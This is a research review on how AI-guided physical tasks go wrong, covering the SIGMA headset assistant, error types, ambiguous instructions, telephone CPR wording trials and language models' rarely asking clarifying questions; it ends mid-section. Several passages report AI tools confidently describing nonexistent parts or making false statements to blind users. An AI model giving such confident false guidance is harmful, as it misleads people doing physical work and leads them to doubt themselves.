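# How AI guidance leads people into errors in physical tasks, and how assistants can detect confusion

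## What guided physical tasks are and where errors enter

A guided task is a physical procedure that a person carries out while a system gives the instructions. Examples include cooking from a recipe, replacing a hard drive, binding a notebook and following a laboratory protocol. The paper manual is the oldest kind of guide, and researchers still study it. In *EgoOops* (Haneji et al., 2024), four graduate students worked from printed instructions while a head-mounted camera recorded their hands. A manual gives every reader the same instructions and cannot detect when someone skips a line.

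A scripted voice guide plays the steps aloud one at a time and moves on when the user gives a command. This frees the eyes and hands, but the user may hear each step only once. A headset display can show the instruction where the work is, for instance by drawing an arrow over the knob to turn. Caudell and Mizell demonstrated an early such system for wiring and assembly, and Microsoft later sold one to industry as Dynamics 365 Guides (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2024, *SIGMA*).

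The newest guides combine a language model with a camera. The headset or glasses send the model egocentric video (video from a camera the user wears, showing roughly what they see) or single images from it, and the user can ask about what is on the table. A system that gives instructions and answers questions during the task is an assistant. In principle, it receives far more information about the work than a manual or a recorded voice does. How much of that information it uses depends on the design, and one well-documented system uses very little.

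### One turn with SIGMA

SIGMA is an open-source research assistant from Microsoft. It runs on a HoloLens 2 headset, with most of the computing done on a desktop machine, and guides the user through a fixed, unbranching list of steps and sub-steps. *SIGMACOLLAB* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of a session in which a participant made a pin-back button with a press, and the full prompt behind one of SIGMA's replies.

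The turn began when SIGMA read out a sub-step and showed it on a virtual panel: place the base cutting insert, the bigger of two white pieces, into the base housing with the flat face up. About eleven seconds later the participant said "hmm", and five seconds after that asked, "does this look right". The speech recogniser heard "great" for "right". A keyword spotter searched the text for simple commands such as "next step" and found none, so the software passed the utterance to a language model. Along with it went the recipe, the current sub-step, the timed dialogue since the instruction, a warning about recognition errors, and one greyscale image from the moment the participant started to speak. The model then had to put the utterance into one of four classes:

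- *question*: the user is asking about the current step, and the model also writes an answer for SIGMA to speak;
- *no-question*: the user is talking to themselves or repeating the instruction, and SIGMA stays silent;
- *next-step*: the user wants to go on, or describes the sub-step as finished, and SIGMA advances;
- *step-navigation*: the user asks for some other step, or is already on it, and SIGMA jumps there.

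The model chose *question* and wrote that the insert looked correctly placed. SIGMA spoke this answer four to five seconds after the participant began to ask. The participant said "great next step", and SIGMA gave the next instruction.

The model used the image here only because the participant asked a question. When a user says "next step", the keyword spotter handles the command without sending an image to the model, and SIGMA advances based only on what the user said. By default, the model also labels any utterance it cannot place as *no-question*, so a garbled request for help gets no response.

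Utterances are hard to sort into the four classes because the same word can belong to more than one. In a pilot with an earlier version of SIGMA, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2024), in *Is This It?*, collected 26 sessions from nine participants and hand-labelled 284 utterances, excluding plain navigation commands and replies to SIGMA's own prompts. Self-talk made up 42%, requests for assistance 38%, utterances about moving between steps 13% and acknowledgements 7%. The speech recogniser returned "Ok" on its own 33 times. Twelve of these meant that the step was done, eleven were self-talk and ten acknowledged something SIGMA had said, so an assistant that took every "Ok" as a report of completion would have been wrong 21 times. Since the word alone doesn't distinguish these uses, Bohus and colleagues point to timing, tone of voice and the history of the user's actions.

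### Common ground

The participant who asked "does this look right" was seeking what psychologists who study conversation call common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build it. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. The exchange is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Until then, the listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, or heard every word without understanding what the speaker meant.

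People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. Clark and Brennan list the common forms of this evidence: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, and continued attention. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applies the same idea to work with AI and includes goals and situational awareness among the things the parties must share.

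In a guided task, much of this shared knowledge is about the objects in front of the user. Most of the questions in the SIGMA pilot were about an object, an action or a state, such as what the base housing was, how much to fill, or whether the handle bar should be up or down. One participant held up a part and asked, "Is this it?" "It" referred to a part that SIGMA had named, and "this" to the part in his hand, so answering correctly required both the dialogue and the image.

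In Clark and Brennan's account, "next step" is a fitting next turn, and between two people it would be good evidence that the listener had understood the instruction. It is not evidence that the listener carried the instruction out correctly. A user can understand exactly where the insert goes, seat it upside down, and say "next step" in the same tone.

### Human error and its four types

The usual account of how that happens comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter in a National Academies report on patient safety, cites his definition of an error as the failure of a planned series of mental or physical actions to achieve its intended result, when that failure is not due to chance. Following Reason, the chapter separates failures of execution from failures of planning. A cook who means to add salt but picks up the sugar has made a slip, and one who forgets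 the salt has had a lapse. In a mistake, the actions go as planned but the plan is wrong. Guided tasks complicate this because much of the plan comes from the assistant, so the user can do everything as intended and still get the wrong result.

Reason's scheme also covers faulty instructions. It distinguishes active errors, made by the person doing the work, from latent errors, which originate earlier in design or management and can cause many different active errors before anyone finds them. A badly worded recipe is a latent error, and everyone who uses the recipe is exposed to it.

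Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* explains why omissions are the most frequent type of error. A person can leave out an action when forming the plan, holding the intention in memory, carrying it out, or checking the work afterwards. Interruptions make omissions more likely, since a person who returns to a task may overestimate how far they had got and skip a step. They may also underestimate it and repeat one. Reason sees under-specification as common to nearly all errors. Something needed for correct performance is missing, such as attention, knowledge, or a clear view, and the mind fills the gap with whatever is frequent and familiar in that setting.

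These categories depend on what a person intended, which a camera cannot record. *Error Detection in Egocentric Procedural Task Videos* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines four error types by comparing what the person does with the recipe. *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four types in an assistant for augmented-reality headsets.

| Error type | What the person does | Kitchen example |
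|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skips a step | Leaves the bananas off the tortilla |
| Modification | Does the step in a different way from the recipe | Stirs the tea with a knife instead of a spoon |
| Addition | Does a step that the recipe does not contain | Puts raisins on the tortilla when making pinwheels |
| Slip | Does the step in a way that misses its goal | Pours the water into a different bowl from the one with the oats |

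Lee and colleagues use "slip" differently from Reason. They apply it to any step that has failed and needs repair, whatever the person intended, and they label the repair separately as a correction. A modification may be harmless, such as stirring tea with a knife, and some modifications are deliberate. An assistant that treated every departure from the recipe as an error would raise many false alarms.

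The table has no separate row for steps done in the wrong order. RegulAR handles these errors through prerequisites, so starting a step too early reveals that an earlier one was omitted. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) instead treats them as a separate type, transposition, in a scheme of five types. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) uses two broader categories, procedural mistakes, where the person omits, adds or reorders steps, and execution mistakes, where the technique, tool, quantity or timing is wrong.

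These sources contain little information on how often each type of error occurs in real kitchens. Participants acted out scripts that Lee and colleagues prepared for the faulty recordings. Loginova and Keller link omissions to overloaded memory and to attention that fades towards the end of a procedure, and wrong execution to unfamiliarity early on and fatigue later. They took those tendencies from cognitive theory to generate believable mistakes for video.

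### Confusion and silent error

Confusion is the state of being stuck or unsure how to go on, and needing help. *Uh, This One?* (Stiber, Bohus and Andrist, 2024) measures it as the moments when a user is "stuck" and needs assistance. A silent error is a mistake that the user makes without noticing, and so without showing confusion. Confusion detectors work from the user's gaze, hands and speech, where confusion may show. A silent error shows only in the objects and the order of events, so an assistant needs some form of step tracking to find it.

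Reason remarks that people fail to notice many of their own errors. Ye and colleagues identify an added cause in guided tasks, where the work occupies the user's hands and mind and leaves little capacity for noticing deviations. Most assistants wait for a question, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* that users cannot ask about a problem they are unaware of.

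Ye and colleagues also observed what people do ask. Six participants wore a headset that showed static instructions and could consult the model GPT-4V by voice. Three set up a hybrid meeting and three made a mug cake, and the researchers had built likely points of failure into both tasks. Participants often stopped to check whether they were on course, with questions such as "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?" The sample was small, and the study was meant only to find out what users need. But people ask these questions when they already have a doubt, and someone who has left out the flour without noticing has no reason to ask.

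### What happened in SigmaCollab

The fullest public record of untrained people working with an assistant of this kind is SigmaCollab, a dataset that Bohus and colleagues released in 2025. They recruited 21 of their co-workers at Microsoft and gave each up to six tasks. Participants could abandon a task at any point and were not supposed to talk to the researcher, who followed the session from behind a panel. The team dropped ten of the 95 sessions because of crashes and performance problems. The remaining 85 total nearly 14 hours and include 1,583 sub-step attempts and 3,296 user utterances.

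| Task | Sessions | Correct | Wrong result | Abandoned | System failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nespresso coffee | 17 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Hard drive | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Skateboard wheels | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Pin-back button | 12 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 70% |
| Notebook | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 53.8% |
| Margarita mocktail | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
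| Mojito mocktail | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Whiskey sour mocktail | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| All | 85 | 60 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 75% |

The success rate is 60 out of 80 sessions, excluding the five system failures. A session counted as correct if the objects ended in the same state as in an expert's demonstration, even if the user made and corrected mistakes along the way.

Users reached the last step in 68 sessions. In eight of these, about 12%, the result was wrong even though the user had reported each step done. All eight came from the notebook, the mojito and the whiskey sour, probably because users can finish these tasks despite a mistake. A drink with too little lime juice pours like any other, and the binding machine punches paper whether or not the user has pulled out the right peg. Mistakes with the coffee machine are harder to work past, and all of its failed sessions ended with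 the task abandoned. The label covers only the state of the objects, so some of the eight users may have realised at the end that something was wrong. On the other hand, the count excludes sessions that the researcher stopped after an irreversible mistake, such as breaking a button in the press.

Speech recognition was poor, with an average word error rate of 20.2%, or about one word in five, partly because the team used the smallest and fastest version of the Whisper recogniser to reduce delays. The sessions ran between February and April 2025, the first 28 with GPT-4o, the next 27 with GPT-4o-mini and the last 30 with GPT-4o again. Current models are far stronger, and using one would probably reduce the share of bad answers and abandoned tasks. This doesn't apply to the eight wrong results, because SIGMA advances when the user says so, without consulting the language model.

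### Four routes to error

Errors enter a guided task in four ways, and the SIGMA studies have material on each. One is an unclear instruction, which leaves the user to choose between interpretations. For example, the skateboard recipe calls for adjusting the kingpin nut "if necessary" until it has the desired tightness, but someone who has never ridden a skateboard is unlikely to know how tight it should be.

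Errors can also enter when a question goes unasked. While attaching another insert to the button press, the participant in the printed transcript said "hmm" twice, then "okay next step" 21 seconds after the first "hmm". Perhaps nothing was wrong. But neither side made a clarification request, a question to settle what the other party meant, and none of SIGMA's four classes covers asking what a "hmm" was about.

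A user may also follow an instruction that is wrong. Researchers wrote the SigmaCollab recipes and refined them in pilots, but SIGMA can also have a language model generate the whole recipe for a new task. A model also answers the user's questions during the task. It based its "yes" about the cutting insert on one greyscale image, and a participant who hears "yes" has little reason to look again.

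The last way errors enter is through a wrong belief about the task state, meaning which steps are done, which are under way and what condition the objects are in. An assistant's "belief" is just what its software has recorded. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that follows egocentric video and offers guidance without being asked. It announced that a step was done while one participant was still scooping peanut butter and wanted more. In SigmaCollab's eight wrong results, SIGMA's record came from the user and listed every step as finished, but the notebook or the drink was wrong.

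## How instructions become ambiguous

An instruction is ambiguous when a person can understand every word of it and still carry it out in more than one way, and at least one of those ways gives the wrong result. An invented instruction for a coffee machine has most of the possible faults in one sentence:

> Open the cover next to the handle, take out the filter and rinse it, then put the cartridge back and turn the knob.

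If the machine has a cover on each side of the handle, "next to" could mean either one. The instruction switches from "filter" to "cartridge" halfway through and puts five actions in one sentence. It omits which way to turn the knob, how far to turn it, and how to tell that the filter has locked into place. It also fits only the older version of the machine, because the newer one takes a disposable filter that users shouldn't rinse.

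### Which part, and by what name

People working with their hands often refer to things without naming them. In the SIGMA pilot, Bohus and colleagues found the word "it" in 21% of utterances, compared with 3% in OpenEQA, a benchmark whose questions people wrote after watching videos of homes. One user asked whether the white base was the thing they had just put on. Others didn't know a term ("What is the pin line?") or had to choose between two candidates ("Is it the blue capsule or the brown capsule?"). SIGMA's instructions relied on part names that users had to learn as they went along. A phrase like "the white piece you just put on" would have been easier for them to understand.

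A vague reference is much harder to resolve without sight. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied blind people who used AI tools to turn product manuals into instructions they could follow by touch. One tool described a control on an alarm clock as "a switch next to the snooze button". When a participant asked where to find AL1, the setting for the first alarm, the Be-My-AI app's answer was "on the alarm set button", and the participant had to ask where that button was. "Left" and "right" are also ambiguous because they change when the user turns the object round. Participants wanted each step to begin with how to hold the device, for instance with the logo towards them and the hinge away.

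The tools also changed the names of parts from one answer to the next. They called one piece of a desk organiser "a rectangular mesh", then a "shelf", then a "black panel", and also called the clock's sliders "buttons" and "tabs". A listener may reasonably take a new name to mean a new part and start looking for it. Sometimes the tools described parts that did not exist. One woman, unable to tell a false reference from an unclear one, told the researchers that she had kept running her hands over a device to find a button that wasn't there, and had begun to doubt herself rather than the instructions.

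### Too many actions, no limit, no sign of completion

Another participant in that study, who was setting up a printer, left the protective tape on the ink cartridge, and the printer would not start. Both the manual and Be-My-AI had mentioned the tape, but in the middle of a long step. A sighted reader can glance back over a sentence and spot the action they missed, whereas someone listening has to hear the whole step again and remember which parts they have done. Several participants knew they had made a mistake in a step but couldn't tell where.

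Manuals often show directions and amounts only in pictures. *Guided Reality* (Zhao, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 illustrated steps from 16 manuals for equipment such as sewing machines, rice cookers and laser cutters. The pictures showed which component to use, which way it moves, how to place the hand and how to apply a tool. With "open the top cover", for example, an arrow shows the direction. Software that converts the page to plain text can lose the arrow. This seems to have happened to a man adjusting a temperature dial, who heard only "turn the knob" and had to guess the direction and how many degrees one turn represented. Sighted users have the same problem when guidance is spoken. One SIGMA user asked how much force to use on a handle.

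An instruction can supply the missing limit by naming a sign of completion. "Turn until it clicks" gives the user both a stopping point and a way to check the result. The "desired tightness" in SIGMA's skateboard recipe gives a beginner neither. Participants in Padma Reddy and colleagues' study also wanted to know what to do if the sign never came, for example whether to back the part off and realign it.

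An unstated condition is probably the hardest fault for an author to notice, because the instruction reads well without it. The alarm clock in the study has two alarms and a switch that selects between them. A user who sets the first alarm exactly as instructed won't hear it ring if the switch is on the second. Users discover such conditions when the object doesn't match the instructions, as when someone told SIGMA, "I don't see a maximum fill line."

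Here is the coffee-machine instruction again, with the faults repaired:

1. Look at the label under the water tank. If it reads "Model 2", stop: you need a new filter instead.
2. Turn the machine so that the water tank faces you.
3. Open the square cover to the left of the handle.
4. Pull out the metal filter behind the cover.
5. Rinse the filter under the tap until the water runs clear.
6. Push the filter back in until it stops.
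7. Turn the black knob above the filter clockwise, about a quarter turn, until it clicks. If it does not click, pull the filter out and go back to step 6.

The new version is roughly four times as long as the old one, which is a drawback, particularly if an assistant reads all seven steps aloud at once.

### What follow-up questions repaired

In principle, a user could clear up each ambiguity by asking the assistant. Padma Reddy and colleagues tested how well this works. They interviewed 15 blind people about products they had recently assembled, learned to use or tried to fix, then watched seven others attempt four tasks with the manufacturers' manuals and the AI tools they normally used, mainly Be-My-AI and Seeing AI, with ChatGPT for some. Participants could ask the experimenter for help only when they could not continue.

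| Task | What made it hard or easy | Steps correct without help |
|---|---|---|
| Desk organiser | 15 parts, some alike to the touch; diagrams; several actions per step | 11% |
| Ring light | Five distinct parts; one action per step | 48% |
| Lamp timer: setting it | Visual dial markings; two-column bilingual manual | 11% |
| Lamp timer: finding a fault | No troubleshooting instructions | 0% |
| Alarm clock: setting it | Numbered diagrams and abbreviations; six-column manual | 0% |
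| Alarm clock: finding a fault | No troubleshooting instructions | 0% |

Only one participant finished any task without help, a former carpenter who assembled the ring light in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. Scoring was strict because one error made every later step count as wrong. Even so, the better results on the ring light fit this section's account of ambiguity, because each step in its manual covered a single action and included both what to do and how to do it. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of parts, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the step format.

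Participants replayed the AI tools' long, multi-action steps eight to ten times each. They spent 20 to 30% of their task time asking again for clarification, and the answers rarely helped. Even when participants said they were blind and asked for something they could feel, about 80% of responses still relied on colours, labels or figure numbers. Experienced users wrote tighter prompts, reused the exact part names and told the tool to leave out anything visual, but they were no more accurate than beginners. Photographs often made things worse. Someone who sent a picture of the timer and asked whether a control was the override switch might be told that the image showed a person holding a timer.

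When an answer addressed the wrong step, such as explaining panel F to someone who had asked about panels A and D, participants usually noticed and recovered by asking again. They had much more trouble with confidently stated errors about the parts themselves. The researchers found some kind of false statement in 64% of all responses.

Participants needed nearly 80% fewer further clarifications with the experimenter's help than with the AI tools. The experimenter described how each part felt, said how to hold the object, gave the action and then a way to check it, and moved on only when the participant said "Next". Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the experimenter also knew the product, could see the participant's hands and did not invent parts. The tools are dated (Be-My-AI ran on GPT-4), and a current model would probably make fewer false statements. Sighted users would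 get stuck less often on the same instructions because they can look at the object.

### Telephone CPR, where wording has been measured

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to change a few words, keep everything else the same and measure what people physically do. Studies of telephone CPR come closest to this. When someone's heart stops, an emergency dispatcher can talk an untrained caller through chest compressions, and a training manikin can record the depth of each compression. International guidelines recommend 50 to 60 mm.

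Most of the trials compared telling people how deep to push with telling them to push as hard as they can. Mirza, Brown and colleagues pooled two randomised trials in which callers heard either "push as hard as you can" or "push down firmly 2in. (5cm)" (*Instructions to "push as hard as you can" improve average chest compression depth*, 2008). Rodriguez, Sutton and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a manikin the size of a six-year-old (*Simplified dispatcher instructions improve bystander chest compression quality during simulated pediatric resuscitation*, 2014). Painter, Chavez and colleagues tested a whole simplified script that included the phrase "push as hard as you can" (*Changes to DA-CPR instructions*, 2014). In the smallest of the four studies, van Tulder, Roth and colleagues had people continue compressions for ten minutes (*"Push as Hard as You Can" Instruction for Telephone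 Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, 2014).

| Trial | People with depth data | Mean depth, told 2 inches or 5 cm | Mean depth, told to push as hard as they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirza and colleagues | 332 | 29.7 mm | 36.4 mm |
| Rodriguez and colleagues (child manikin) | 128 | 36 mm | 43 mm |
| Painter and colleagues | 70 | 25 mm | 32 mm |
| van Tulder and colleagues | 26 | 44.1 mm | 46.1 mm |

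In three of the four trials, the gain was about 7 mm. The fourth found no significant difference, but it had 13 people in each group, and its 95% confidence interval, from 6.9 mm shallower to 10.8 mm deeper, is compatible with the other three results. None of the averages reached 50 mm. Some evidence also comes from real emergencies. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 studies, describes a study of 1,296 calls in Singapore, where dispatchers replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". Callers began compressions sooner after the change, though a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes.

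The vaguer phrase did better, even though "5 cm" specifies an amount and "turn the knob" doesn't, because few people can judge 5 cm. In *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 100 adults in Seoul to draw a 50 mm line, and only a quarter came within 5 mm. When the participants tried to press a manikin to that depth, they averaged 44.5 mm. After they saw a printed 50 mm line, they averaged 44.7 mm. To follow the number, a caller has to imagine a length, turn it into a depth and find the force that produces it.

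Callers can follow "as hard as you can" without measuring anything, because they push to the limit of their own strength. The phrase suits CPR because untrained people tend to press too lightly, but following it with a screw in soft plastic would strip the thread. Even in CPR, it may make people less likely to let the chest rise fully between compressions. In Rodriguez and colleagues' trial, 34 of the 64 people told to push hard did so, compared with 48 of the 64 given the number. So an instruction has to give an amount that the user can sense and that counters the error users are likely to make.

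### Does more detail cure ambiguity?

Some evidence supports adding detail to instructions that fail because they leave things out. Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023), in *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, changed one question in a German dispatch script. They replaced a question about whether the person was breathing normally with "When you tilt the head backward, does the chest rise and fall?" The share of callers who checked for breathing rose from 9 of 14 to 25 of 27, and 19 of the 27 tilted the head, which nobody had done with the old wording. Compressions also started sooner, after 80 seconds instead of 95, although the new question was longer. The researchers did not randomise the sessions (the first 20 used the old wording and the rest the new), but the head tilts are hard to explain except by the new wording, since only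 the new question mentioned tilting.

In Painter and colleagues' trial, by contrast, simplifying a script may have removed a useful detail. The conventional script included the instruction to put the heel of the hand on the centre of the chest, "right between the nipples", while the simplified one used only "the middle of the chest". Callers had their hands in the right place for an average of 63% of compressions with the simplified script, against 86% with the conventional one. The researchers suspect that the missing landmark caused the difference. However, nearly everyone in the German study placed their hands correctly after hearing "in the middle of the chest", although that team judged position from video and accepted any placement within a square 9 cm wide.

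Other additions did harm. The review *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports another trial by van Tulder's group, with eight people in each of four arms. Callers who heard "push down firmly 5cm" once compressed the chest by an average of 43 mm. The average was 32 mm for those who heard it every 20 seconds, 20 mm for those who heard that the depth was "very important", and 22 mm for those who heard both. Callers' hands were off the chest for 60 seconds in the first arm and more than two minutes in each of the others. The groups were tiny, but the extra words gave callers nothing new to do or look for, and may have made them stop to listen. In a trial that Dainty and colleagues describe, telling callers to undress the patient did give them a new action, but it delayed the first compression without improving the ones that followed.

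Language models tend to add words of this less useful kind. Bohus and colleagues noticed that SIGMA's answers, correct or not, were often generic and too long-winded for someone in the middle of a task. Length can make people miss an instruction, as happened with the printer tape, even though both the manual and the app included it.

But shorter instructions are not always better. Participants found the experimenter's explanation of the desk organiser easy to follow, although it used more than 200 words for an overview and a single step. Most of those words told the participant what to feel for, where to put it or how to check it, and the experimenter gave them in small portions at the participant's own pace. The objection is therefore only partly right. Detail helps when it identifies a part, sets a limit the user can sense or describes a sign they can check, and it helps most when the user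 gets one action at a time.

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) tested that last idea with 42 untrained students in Thailand. Half followed the national 21-step script and half followed a version with 16 prompts, each containing one action. Students with the shorter script recognised the cardiac arrest in a median of 52 seconds rather than 74, partly because it left out the address check, and rated their mental effort at 4 rather than 6 on a nine-point scale. They also began compressions earlier, at 188 seconds rather than 260, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample this small, and no student in either group compressed the chest to a depth of 5 cm.

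Some errors seem correctable only when the instructor has some view of the work, however clear the wording is. In *A randomized controlled simulation trial comparing video-assisted with telephone-assisted and unassisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, 96% of students whose dispatcher could see them on video had their hands in the right place by the end, compared with 57% of those on a voice call. Giving one action at a time also has a drawback. Tippayanate and colleagues saw students pause for explicit confirmation before acting, and most of them also stopped compressions when the dispatcher briefly fell silent.

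## Why users and assistants fail to ask for clarification

People ask for clarification when they suspect they have misunderstood something. The students who waited for a dispatcher's confirmation had such a doubt, but an ambiguous instruction often raises none because the listener settles on one meaning without noticing the other. An assistant can also ask, for instance when the user says something ambiguous. Language models seldom do, even when they can identify the ambiguity if told to look for it.

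### How well people judge their own understanding

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly tested whether speakers can tell when listeners have misunderstood them. Each of 40 speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud to one listener while trying to convey a particular meaning. For example, "Angela shot the man with the gun" leaves open who had the gun. The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous, but still believed they had been understood 72% of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. Listeners actually understood 61% of the sentences, according to Schonwlad's article *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. Listeners were no less confident when they misunderstood a sentence than when they understood it.

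Another 37 people, who heard recordings of the speakers and also knew the intended meanings, estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which is much closer to the actual rate. Keysar and Henly concluded that speaking makes one's own words seem clearer than they are. If the same applies to writing, the author of a recipe is a poor judge of its clarity, and a colleague would judge it better, even one who already knew the task.

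Listeners can overestimate how well they understand a speaker even more than the speaker does. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau and colleagues seated 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers back to back. One person said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and the other chose among four written meanings, ranging from ordinary curiosity to suspicion of an affair. Listeners chose correctly 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they thought they had been right 85% of the time. Speakers thought listeners had been right 70% of the time.

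In 61% of the exchanges, both people believed the communication had worked, but in 48% of those the listener had chosen the wrong meaning. So about 29% of all exchanges ended in a misunderstanding that neither person suspected, and neither had any reason to ask a question. Confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers. The researchers also played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese, and these listeners were right 35% of the time but thought they were right 65% of the time.

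The experiment allowed no feedback, whereas people in conversation can find and repair such errors. A user with a printed manual is in much the same position as these listeners, but a user with an assistant should do better. Still, people can misunderstand each other in conversation without noticing. Lau and colleagues cite a study of hospital interns handing over patients at a change of shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered the most important information, yet the interns thought the handovers had gone well. Feedback can also be ambiguous. A man named Bassok once spelled his surname for a travel agent, who took the last two letters as "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Bass.

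Partial knowledge seems to make the illusion worse. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) used a similar task with 116 Italians who had never learned Spanish or Chinese. All of them saw a translation of each sentence and had to work out what the speaker meant.

| Listeners | Language heard | Actually right | Thought they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
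| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Native Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |

The Italians understood more of the Spanish, but their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that 296 Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding more for the Chinese dialect than for Spanish, although they were about equally accurate on both. A beginner who hears "place the base cutting insert into the base housing" may make a similar mistake, because they know every word but don't know the parts. These experiments tested tone of voice with phrases chosen for their ambiguity, so their error rates don't apply to guided tasks. But in guided tasks too, feeling that you have understood is probably weak evidence that you have.

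### Why users with doubts may stay silent

Some users notice a problem but still don't ask about it, partly because they can't put the question into words. Li and colleagues write that users often lack the expertise to form a suitable question, though they didn't measure this. The SIGMA user who asked "Is this it?" could rely on the camera to show the part, but on a voice call he would have had to describe it.

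Users may also fail to ask because their hands are busy. Someone pressing two glued parts together can speak but may not be able to type or aim a phone's camera. A headset helps if the speech recogniser picks up the question and the software passes it on.

Users may also blame themselves, as the blind participant did when she couldn't find a button that didn't exist. They are then likely to keep searching when they should question the instruction. After several unhelpful answers from the assistant, guessing can also be a sensible choice. The evidence for all these reasons comes from watching small numbers of people, so it is much weaker than the evidence that people overestimate their understanding.

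### How often language models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with those people wrote at the same points in conversations. The researchers took 100 human conversations each from collections of English lessons, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled both sets of messages for clarification requests, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, which all help build common ground. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these.

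In one lesson, a student explained that she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checked what she meant by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility. Its reply was polite and on topic, but it did not clarify the student's position.

For *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues labelled logs of real use from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. They compared these with MultiWOZ, in which people played the assistant. The table gives the share of assistant turns, whether by a model or a person, that contained a clarification.

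| Conversations | Study | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lessons | Shaikh and colleagues, 2023 | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Emotional support | Shaikh and colleagues, 2023 | 3.1% | 0% |
| Persuasion | Shaikh and colleagues, 2023 | 0.3% | 0% |
| WildChat and Bing Chat | Shaikh and colleagues, 2025 | – | 2% |
| MultiWOZ | Shaikh and colleagues, 2025 | 2% | – |

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The humans in this comparison were the models' users, who started one in 6% of turns. People playing the assistant started one in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models, so the ratio alone doesn't show that models ask less than a human assistant would.

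Users' later responses are better evidence of a problem. They corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a language model, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. This comparison is rough because the requests differed between the collections. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people. A long answer may cover what the user meant, but someone with wet hands has to listen to all of it.

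Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with a sign of trouble, such as the user correcting or rephrasing an earlier request. After one such turn, the next also showed trouble 30% of the time. Some of this clustering may reflect requests that were difficult throughout.

### Recognising an ambiguity without acting on it

A model might fail to ask for clarification because it cannot detect the ambiguity, or because it detects the ambiguity and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, distinguished these causes using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. They told ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and in a separate run told them to answer it. Most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them. When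 answering, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The result is limited because the prompt in the second run requested an answer, which discourages questions, and because the models tested were old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so a model that asked for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity would have asked far too often.

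When Su and Cardie added relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models asked for clarification even less often. They seem to have treated the text as a sign that the question was answerable, although it didn't clarify what the user meant. In guided tasks, an assistant normally has the whole recipe in its prompt, which could have the same effect. The recipe may describe the nut in detail without showing which nut the user is holding.

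The way developers train models partly explains why assistants fail to ask for clarification. Developers commonly train a model first to imitate example conversations, then through preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. Shaikh and colleagues' 2023 study followed a small open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages. Imitation had no measurable effect on how closely the model's use of questions and acknowledgements matched where people used them. During preference optimisation, the match got steadily worse. In the preference data, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

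Comparing single assistant replies favors answers over clarifying questions, because an answer looks useful immediately, while a question becomes useful only after the user responds, which is after the comparison ends.

### What an early wrong guess costs

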